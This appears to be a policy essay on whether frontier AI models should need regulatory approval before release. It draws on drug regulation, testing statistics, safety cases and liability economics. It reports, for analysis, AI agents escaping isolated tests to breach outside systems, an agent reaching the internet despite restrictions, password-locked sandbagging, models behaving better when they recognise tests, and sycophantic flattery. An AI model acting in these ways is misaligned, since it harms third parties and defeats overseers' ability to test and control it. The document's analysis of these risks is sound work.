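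The predictions are the most original part of this plan. A developer has to pay for security it doesn't need if its prediction of a model's performance is too high, and risks an interruption to training if it is too low. For example, the agency could pause the run if a model matched the best existing systems after a third of its training and was still improving quickly. Officials could notice unexpected progress even without a test for the danger itself. However, the methods for predicting general performance may miss an ability that appears suddenly.

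The agency would also need to know that the model in use was the one it had tested. A developer could obtain approval for one model and then run another. Researchers have even trained models to imitate weaker ones until they receive a password. *Certified Safe* suggests technical checks on the training data and computing power, but rates unauthorised deployment as a "deep" challenge, meaning one that needs much more work before approval can succeed.

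### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA has a partial answer to frequent updates. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device, based on the future changes the company describes in its application. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined Change Control Plans For Devices*, the company can then make changes without applying again, as long as they are consistent with the approved plan.

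According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three main parts. For a program that looks for strokes in brain scans, the company first describes the change, such as retraining the program on images from a new scanner. It then explains how it will develop and test the update, for example by requiring the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one in scans not used in training. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the change. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the final guidance for AI devices, which the FDA issued in December 2024 and updated in August 2025. A planned change must generally keep the device within its intended use.

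The law contains two safeguards that would also make sense for frontier models. First, the device must be safe and effective "without any change", so a company can't win approval by promising to repair it later. Second, the U.S. Code allows a competitor seeking 510(k) clearance to use as a predicate only the version of the device from before any changes under the plan. This stops small, unreviewed changes from lowering the standard for the next device.

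A frontier model with monthly updates could drift in the same way. Suppose the approved version refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a test, and the plan allows each update to score up to one percentage point lower than the last. After a year of updates, the rate could be 87 per cent. If the company had to compare every update with the approved version instead, the rate could not fall below 98 per cent.

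Whether a plan could cover an update depends on what the update does:

- **A repair for a newly discovered jailbreak.** This fits well, because the company can state in advance which tests the repair must pass. The plan should also limit how many harmless requests the model may refuse, since Anthropic's new safeguard for Fable 5 blocked more of them.
- **Retraining that makes the model a better programmer.** This fits badly, because the company can't know what else will improve, and a better programmer may also be a better hacker. The plan could require new tests for dangerous abilities and a full application if any score passed a set limit.
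- **A new tool that lets the model control the user's computer.** This creates new uses and new ways to cause harm, so the company should have to apply again.

Change control plans could therefore handle many routine updates to a frontier model. They are less reliable here than for the stroke program, which has one job and a clear measure of success. *Certified Safe* is more permissive about updates that fix safety problems after release. The developer would notify the agency, which could have some of the tests repeated while people kept using the model.

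### Is release too late?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into real systems belonging to Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

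Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models, including one for internal use, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 outside systems. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run.

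Requiring approval at release would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during tests and training. It might even cause more of them, because companies would have to test dangerous abilities more often. Drug law addresses the risks of testing by regulating human trials as well as the finished product. An AI regulator could likewise review tests that might reach other people's computers. It could judge whether a test system is isolated more easily than whether a general-purpose model is safe, although two leading developers failed to isolate their test systems properly.

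Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that most of the risk lies in internal deployment. Employees may use a model months before the public does, with fewer safeguards, and may give it access to the company's own code and use it to build the next model. If a model escaped human control, internal deployment would be a likely place for it to happen, so his objection is strong for that risk. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can't use a model available only to the developer's staff unless the criminal is an employee or someone steals the model.

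Slow approval could also widen the gap between the models a company has and those outsiders can examine. During a six-month review, the developer could keep using the model to improve its successors. Amodei's proposed waiting period directly addresses this problem.

Any rule for internal use would need a different legal trigger from drug approval. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's approval requirement applies when a company markets a drug, but a company that uses its own model has nothing to market. *Certified Safe* avoids this gap because its deployment card also covers internal use.

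Enforcement would still be difficult. Officials can detect a huge training run from the computing power it needs, but a developer could secretly copy a finished model and let its engineers use it. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes legal protection for employees who report violations. It cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during official tests. The company gave regulators false explanations until an employee defied his supervisors and told the truth.

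### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are in effect a single computer file. Most leading American developers keep this file on servers they control. When the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could switch them off for everyone. Other developers publish the weights of some models, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers, and hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to restrict or withdraw a model that proves harmful. This would make an open model harder to find, but it wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but people had already shared them widely.

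Users can also remove the safeguards from an open model. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A regulator therefore shouldn't test only the version the developer submits, with its safeguards intact. *Certified Safe* recommends testing a model with the methods its users will have, which for an open model include further training. Those tests still can't cover techniques invented a year later, and by then withdrawing approval would no longer stop people from using the model.

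With open weights, a hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can study how it works, and users keep access when a developer or government shuts down a service. These benefits may easily justify publishing a model with no seriously dangerous abilities. The case for a strict approval requirement is strongest for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because publication can't be undone. But many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, and an American regulator couldn't stop them from publishing.

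Where a regulator has authority, it could require a developer to release a model in stages. The developer would first offer the model through its own servers, where it could still switch the model off, and publish the weights some months later if no serious problem had appeared. This would provide some evidence from real use, but none about the altered versions people could make once they had the weights.

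## Can testing before release find failures nobody has listed?

A developer that releases a model in stages hopes real use will reveal failures its tests missed. Tests miss failures for different reasons, and running more tests doesn't always help.

Testing is easiest when people know about a failure but not how often it happens. A drug company can check the liver of everyone in its trials and count the bad results. An AI developer can count how often its model explains how to build a bomb when somebody asks.

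Testing before release is harder when people know what they fear but have no good test for it. Many experts worry that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but no responsible researcher would test this by asking amateurs to make one.

Failures are hardest to find before release when nobody has thought of them. Doctors did not expect the beta-blocker practolol to damage patients' eyes. Animal tests had shown no sign of the problem, and the drug had been on sale in Britain for about four years before doctors linked it to the damage.

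Carpenter and Ezell use two terms from economics for the harder cases. Frank Knight used "uncertainty" in 1921 for situations where people can list the possible events but can't give their probabilities. John Kay and Mervyn King use "radical uncertainty" for situations where people can't even complete the list.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials show no failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean result had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening:

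(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. If one patient has it, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| What the tester wants to show | Trials without a failure | What this would take |
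|---|---|---|
| A side effect strikes fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 | 3,000 patients | A large phase 3 trial |
| A model gives fewer than 1 harmful answer in a million | 3 million answers | 25 years of work for one person who checks an answer every minute |
| A system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 200 years of flying by 5,000 airliners |

At a rate of one harmful answer in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day would produce 1,000 harmful answers daily. A developer can test for a rate this low, because computers can generate 3 million answers quickly and a second model can grade them. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate doubles to two in a million. If it also wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, people have to check about 3,000 answers by hand, which is manageable. For accidental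 failures that a grader can recognise, a model is therefore much easier to test than a drug.

### Why nobody can test software to one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight control program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts.

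One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, but on fewer than one in 1,000 after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last of these to appear would take about 340,000 years. AI developers do something similar when they pay people to find jailbreaks and then train the model to resist them. The early repairs can make a large difference, but the developer can't tell how many weaknesses remain.

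The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, different programmers tend to make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

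AI developers who add several layers of safeguards face the same problem. Suppose the model's own training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their misses are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three, but if the same disguise works against all three, one in 100 does.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a simple design or a careful development process, and they doubted that even this could justify claiming a chance of failure as low as one in a billion.

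Aviation authorities therefore judge how a company wrote its flight software as well as how the software performs in tests. An AI regulator could also judge how a company trained its model, but it would learn less from this. Developers can show that they followed their training procedure, but nobody yet knows which procedures reliably produce a safe model.

### Why AI tests prove less than the rule suggests

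The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a developer tests a model on 3 million short questions and sees no harmful answer. In real use, one conversation in 100 lasts for hours, and the model gives harmful advice in one of every 100 of those. The true failure rate is then one conversation in 10,000, a hundred times the limit the developer calculated, and no number of short questions would reveal it. The trials also have to be independent. If a tester rewords one question 1,000 times, the results are much weaker evidence than answers to 1,000 different questions.

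Attackers make the calculation even less useful because they choose what to type, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the weakness in Fable 5. If only one phrase in a trillion defeats a model's safeguards, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. For deliberate misuse, a more informative measure is how long skilled attackers need to break the safeguards, though it can become outdated as soon as somebody invents a new method.

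AI failures can also spread faster than drug side effects. A rare side effect harms patients one at a time, so doctors may notice it while few people have been hurt, but a jailbreak posted online can work for everyone the same day. Agents that run on the same model also share its faults, which may help explain why hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than they would in real use.

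### A trial with 153 novices

The closest thing to a clinical trial of a frontier AI risk took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

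The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their main tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a kind of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. These steps stand in for making a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which chemicals to use. The AI models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial tested what the models could do, not how well the companies had restricted them.

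Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

AI may have helped people get started. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because they added the analysis after seeing how few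 people had finished.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show whether they doubled the small share who succeed, which would matter a great deal if many people tried. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 500 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a doubling, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

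A larger trial would also take longer to organise, and this one was already slow by AI standards. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then all three companies had released newer models.

### When the test is missing or too easy

METR's problem is instead that models have become too good for its tests. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updated in May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. The estimates also depend on how METR analyses the results, and a correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If a law required extra safeguards for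 models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, nobody could currently say with confidence which models it covered.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want the industry to set shared limits on how capable models may become, based mainly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

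Sometimes a developer could have tested for a failure but didn't. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small experiment had seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

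Researchers had been writing about this habit, called sycophancy, for years, and avoiding it was part of OpenAI's guidelines for its models. But none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release an update checked for it. Like the Boeing employee who asked about MCAS and its single sensor, the expert testers had noticed something, but nobody was obliged to follow it up.

### Looking for harms that nobody expects

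Drug trials can reveal harms that nobody predicted, as long as researchers record everything that happens to the patients. In the trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer compared deaths from all causes between patients who took the drug and patients who didn't, so it didn't need to know in advance how the drug might kill people.

Researchers could test some uses of AI this way. For example, a health service could give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinics and count every death, complaint and emergency admission in both halves. This might reveal a harm that no tester had imagined, but it would need many patients and an assistant that didn't change during the trial.

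The method doesn't work for the worst dangers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power station, the victims won't have been part of a trial, and there is no second society without the model for comparison. The developer can still record everything its agents do, but it can investigate only what someone recognises as odd.

Testers therefore also have to imagine failures. Carpenter calls for a "speculative pathology" of AI, in which describing possible disasters matters at least as much as estimating their probabilities. One obstacle is what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

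With enough imagination, people can invent a catastrophe for almost any technology. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators not to choose the strictest response just because somebody has described a scenario in which the world ends, and they want any such scenario to include how people would probably react. They also recommend combining attacks by testers with other methods, such as studying the calculations inside a model or watching how it behaves in a realistic setting. These methods might reveal a problem that nobody had written a test for, but a clean result would not prove that no such problem exists.

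### What a developer could be asked to show instead

A developer can pass every test on a list without being able to explain why those tests were enough. Some researchers want developers to present a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases in decisions about both developing and deploying a model.

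Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model won't substantially help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer admits that the model knows enough to help, so the argument depends on the safeguards.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests | Biologists wrote 10,000 test requests | Did they try the disguises that attackers use? |
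| The company closes an account after five blocked requests | Employees posed as attackers in a drill | Can one person open many accounts? |
| The company repairs a new jailbreak within a day | Records of earlier repairs | How would it learn of a jailbreak that people keep secret? |

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker with five attempts succeeds about 5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). Opening 20 accounts gives the attacker 100 attempts and raises the chance to 63 per cent. The argument fails unless the company can stop people from opening new accounts, perhaps by checking their identity. More tests of the filter would not have revealed this gap, because it is in how the company runs its service.

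A safety case can also cover some failures that nobody has listed. If an agent has no connection to the outside world, it can't break into another company's servers, whatever goes wrong inside the model. The developer then has to defend a claim about the isolation, which engineers can inspect more easily than the model's behaviour. The claim may still be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be isolated.

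### Oil platforms and the Nimrod crash

Safety cases are common in British nuclear, railway and offshore regulation. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended safety cases, and since the 1990s British law has required one for each offshore installation. The operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. No accident on a British platform has killed nearly as many people since. Safety cases can't be the only reason, because Cullen made more than 100 recommendations and companies also changed their equipment and training.

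A safety case failed badly on the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a very hot pipe. The safety case, which BAE Systems had finished only about a year earlier, had missed this danger.

In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved treated the work as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years was safe. BAE had left many hazards unresolved when it handed over the results. The long record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the air force had added the refuelling equipment in the 1980s and used it more heavily later. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that focused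 on the main dangers, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

Leveson, the software researcher, argues more broadly that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little research on whether safety cases work. Her criticism is especially relevant to AI companies, which write their safety arguments under heavy pressure to release models before their competitors.

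### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve.

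The guidelines aim mainly to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Developers would attack their own isolated test systems to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They would also monitor whether models recognise tests, and would set limits that could block further training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could stop the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alarm in time.

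These precautions are sensible, and the automatic pause doesn't require anyone to have predicted what would set off the alarm. However, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not how employees or customers later use a model. They also leave the decision to the developer's own managers, although OpenAI wants safety to count in those managers' performance reviews.

By November OpenAI had started using safety cases itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new requirements slow its releases. Two weeks later, Altman and Brockman proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that for the first level, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce this or what part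 governments would play.

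## When is it better to approve first than to correct afterwards?

Tests and safety cases take time, and reviewers who rely on them will sometimes hold back a safe model. A government could instead let developers release models freely, then make them pay for any harm and withdraw the models that caused it. The choice depends mainly on whether anyone could undo the harm and whether a reviewer could have foreseen it.

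### When lawsuits are enough

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will usually spend a sensible amount on safety, even without a regulator. It weighs the cost of a precaution against the damages it expects to avoid, as society would want. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether the threat of lawsuits gives companies enough reason to take care or the state should set safety rules in advance. The last column of the table applies these factors to frontier AI.

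| Question | Lawsuits work better if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company knows more than the regulator | Developers know their models best but may underestimate the danger |
| Could the company pay for the harm? | Its assets cover the worst case | Usually for everyday harms, but not for a catastrophe |
| Would the company face a lawsuit? | Victims can tell who harmed them | Often for bad advice, less often for a cyberattack |
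| What does each system cost to run? | Harm is rare, because courts cost money only after something goes wrong | There are few developers to supervise, so rules could be cheap too |

The second question matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company could spend $100 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. But if the company has only $5 billion to lose, its own expected saving is $25 million, so it probably won't spend the $100 million.

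Courts can partly correct for victims who don't sue. Shavell (2008) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* that if a company pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, courts can restore its incentive to prevent harm by awarding four times the damage. But larger awards don't help if the company already can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal process costs at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

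Insurance could make up for a company's lack of money, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate liability policies.

Rules written in advance are also imperfect, because the regulator doesn't know exactly how much risk each company poses. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that society generally gains from using both, as the United States does for drugs.

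Shavell's conditions support safety rules for catastrophic risks from AI, but they don't show that a regulator should approve each model. American car standards, for example, work without prior approval. An argument for approval needs a further reason to stop the product before anyone uses it.

### Why irreversible harm makes waiting valuable

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher gave a reason to delay irreversible decisions, drawn from their work on wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. If people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, it can be better to wait, even when the dam looks slightly better today. Economists call the benefit of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained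 by delaying an irreversible decision.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall. Suppose, with invented figures, that publication would bring $3 billion of benefits if the model is safe and cause $20 billion of harm if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10 per cent. Publishing today has an expected value of:

0.9 × $3bn − 0.1 × $20bn = $0.7bn

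That looks worthwhile. But suppose the developer could first offer the model through its own servers for six months and learn for certain whether it is dangerous. If the wait costs $0.5 billion of the benefits, and the developer then publishes only a safe model, the expected value is:

0.9 × $2.5bn = $2.25bn

Waiting is therefore worth an extra $1.55 billion. The gain would disappear if the developer could recall the weights at the first sign of trouble, because it could then publish immediately and learn from the results. It would also disappear if nobody learned anything during the six months, for example because the model sat in a queue with no one examining it. The developer would then publish with the same 10 per cent risk and smaller benefits, for an expected value of only $0.25 billion.

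Amodei mentions a related difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Waiting helps only if testers or a small group of users can discover the effects before the technology spreads.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD points out that the losses a policy causes may be as permanent as the damage it prevents. For example, a patient may die before a useful medical model arrives, or a start-up may run out of money and close. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always the more cautious one.

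### How strict should a drug trial be?

Drug trials usually apply the same threshold, a 2.5 per cent chance of passing an ineffective drug, whether the disease is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, 2019) calculated which threshold would do the least total harm to patients for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used American data on illness and death to estimate the harm from false approvals and false rejections.

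For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. By this measure, the usual threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, explains why. Only about 1 per cent of patients with the most advanced pancreatic cancer live for five years, so taking a useless drug harms them much less than missing one that works. The paper also gives thresholds of 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The calculation includes both the patients who receive a useless treatment during the trial and everyone who might take the drug later, so a drug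 for 100,000 people needs a larger trial than a drug for 10,000.

Many dying patients would agree with this reasoning. In 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. But in the earlier example, where one drug in ten works, a lenient threshold of 25 per cent would mean that about 71 per cent of approved drugs were useless, instead of a fifth. Doctors would then have to find out for themselves which ones helped.

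The calculation supports stricter tests for AI models whose mistakes would do more harm, and lighter tests or none for the rest. The argument for leniency is harder to apply to AI than to drugs, because a patient with pancreatic cancer accepts the risk of a bad drug in the hope of living longer, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

### A simple test for a gate

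The same weighing of errors can be applied to a frontier model. A gate, meaning a review that can stop a release, pays when:

p × s × k × H > d × b + (1 − p) × f × L

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.02 |
| s | Chance that the review catches a dangerous model | 0.5 |
| k | Share of the harm that happens before anyone can correct it | Varies |
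| H | Total harm if nobody corrects it | Varies |
| d | Delay in months | 1 |
| b | Benefit of release per month | $1bn |
| f | Chance that the review rejects a safe model | 0.05 |
| L | Loss from rejecting a safe model | $2bn |

The left side is the harm the gate prevents on average. It counts only the share *k*, because the government could stop the rest by acting after release. The right side is the cost of delaying the model plus the cost of false rejections. With these figures, the cost is:

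1 × $1bn + 0.98 × 0.05 × $2bn ≈ $1.1bn

Suppose the danger is a wave of fraud that would do $10 billion of harm, a fifth of it before the developer fixed the model. The gate saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $20 million. The gate costs about 55 times as much as it saves, so releasing the model and correcting it afterwards is better.

Now suppose the danger is an engineered virus that would do $1,000 billion of harm, and nobody could correct any of it in time. The gate then saves $10 billion, about nine times its cost.

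| Invented case | p | s | k | H | Gate saves | Gate costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that the developer can stop | 2% | 50% | 0.2 | $10bn | $0.02bn | $1.1bn |
| Catastrophe that nobody can stop | 2% | 50% | 1 | $1,000bn | $10bn | $1.1bn |
| The same catastrophe, with a review that rejects models at random | 2% | 5% | 1 | $1,000bn | $1bn | $1.1bn |
| The same catastrophe, but much less likely | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | $1,000bn | $0.5bn | $1.1bn |

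Even for the catastrophe, prior approval is worth its cost only if the review catches more than about 5.5 per cent of dangerous models ($1.1 billion ÷ $20 billion). If reviewers have no useful test for whether a model helps with viruses, the public bears the cost of the delay and gets little except false reassurance, however severe the potential harm.

A threshold of 5.5 per cent is barely better than chance, since reviewers who rejected one model in 20 at random would catch 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. The threshold is so low because, in this invented example, each release does $20 billion of harm on average, while a model brings only $6 billion of benefits in six months of use. Anyone who believed those figures should want to stop all such releases until developers could make the models safer, rather than rely on a review that misses half of the dangerous ones.

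The result also depends heavily on *p*. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, rather than one in 50, even a perfect review costs slightly more than it saves. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions about approval.

The formula leaves out some effects. Stricter reviewers will usually catch more dangerous models but also reject more safe ones, so *s* and *f* tend to rise together. A review may also find a fault that the developer can repair in a week, in which case a rejection would do much less harm.

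### Thirty days in the life of a model

The 30- or 45-day reviews under discussion in Washington are short by the standards of drug regulation, but they would take up much of the time a model spends at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index of capability, puts the median time a model spends at the top of that index at about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take about 61 per cent of that time, and a 45-day review about 92 per cent.

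People keep using a model after a better one appears, so it is fairer to compare the length of a review with the model's time in service. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT from April to October 2026. A 30-day review would equal about 17 per cent of that period, and a 45-day review about a quarter. A review as long as the FDA's would have lasted at least as long as the whole period. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts a typical model's time in service at 10 to 15 months, and a 30-day review would be 7 to 10 per cent of that.

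These percentages can exaggerate the loss. Users still have the old model while they wait for the new one, so *b* should include only the improvement. The delays also don't necessarily accumulate. If developers keep working on the next model during the review, the public stays 30 days behind, but progress continues at the same speed. If that work stopped during each review, the time between generations would grow from seven weeks (49 days) to 79 days, and progress would slow by more than a third. Letting the work continue avoids this slowdown but doesn't remove the risks of internal deployment.

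### Who pays for the delay?

The strongest objection to delaying a model's release is that it also keeps the model from people who defend computer systems. Giving defenders access first solves much of this problem. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos. Even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* considers early access for defenders reasonable. The delay can then reduce harm, because defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers get the model. Organisations overlooked for early access, such as a small hospital, are worse off because they may get the model on the same day as criminals.

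A fixed delay hurts small developers more than large ones. A start-up with enough cash for six months would spend a sixth of it during a 30-day review, while a large company could rely on income from its existing products. The essay raises the same concern about university laboratories and open-source developers, but thresholds like those in Anthropic's framework would exempt most of them.

Requiring approval before release prevents less harm when foreign companies can release similar models. If a foreign company will publish an equally dangerous model in two months, refusing the domestic one prevents only the harm that would have happened in those two months. Requiring foreign companies to get approval before they sell to Americans would not help much if they publish the weights. Guerreiro and colleagues consider international cooperation essential where harm crosses borders. Foreign competition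 is a better argument against long reviews and outright refusals than against a 30-day review, which shortens a developer's lead by at most 30 days.

### What recent economic models conclude

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In the model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If a disaster comes, some industries can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If people initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive, then 20 years without one lower their estimate to about 8 per cent.

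It is therefore best to adopt the technology in the least dangerous industries first and speed up later. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that a disaster would do one to five times as much damage as an industry produces, and that half of the industries couldn't switch back to the old technology. The best plan took about 40 years to reach every industry, and almost 60 when the new technology improved by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6.

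When the possible damage is large, faster improvement is a reason to wait longer before adopting a technology. Faster improvement makes the technology more useful but also more destructive, and most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them. If the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

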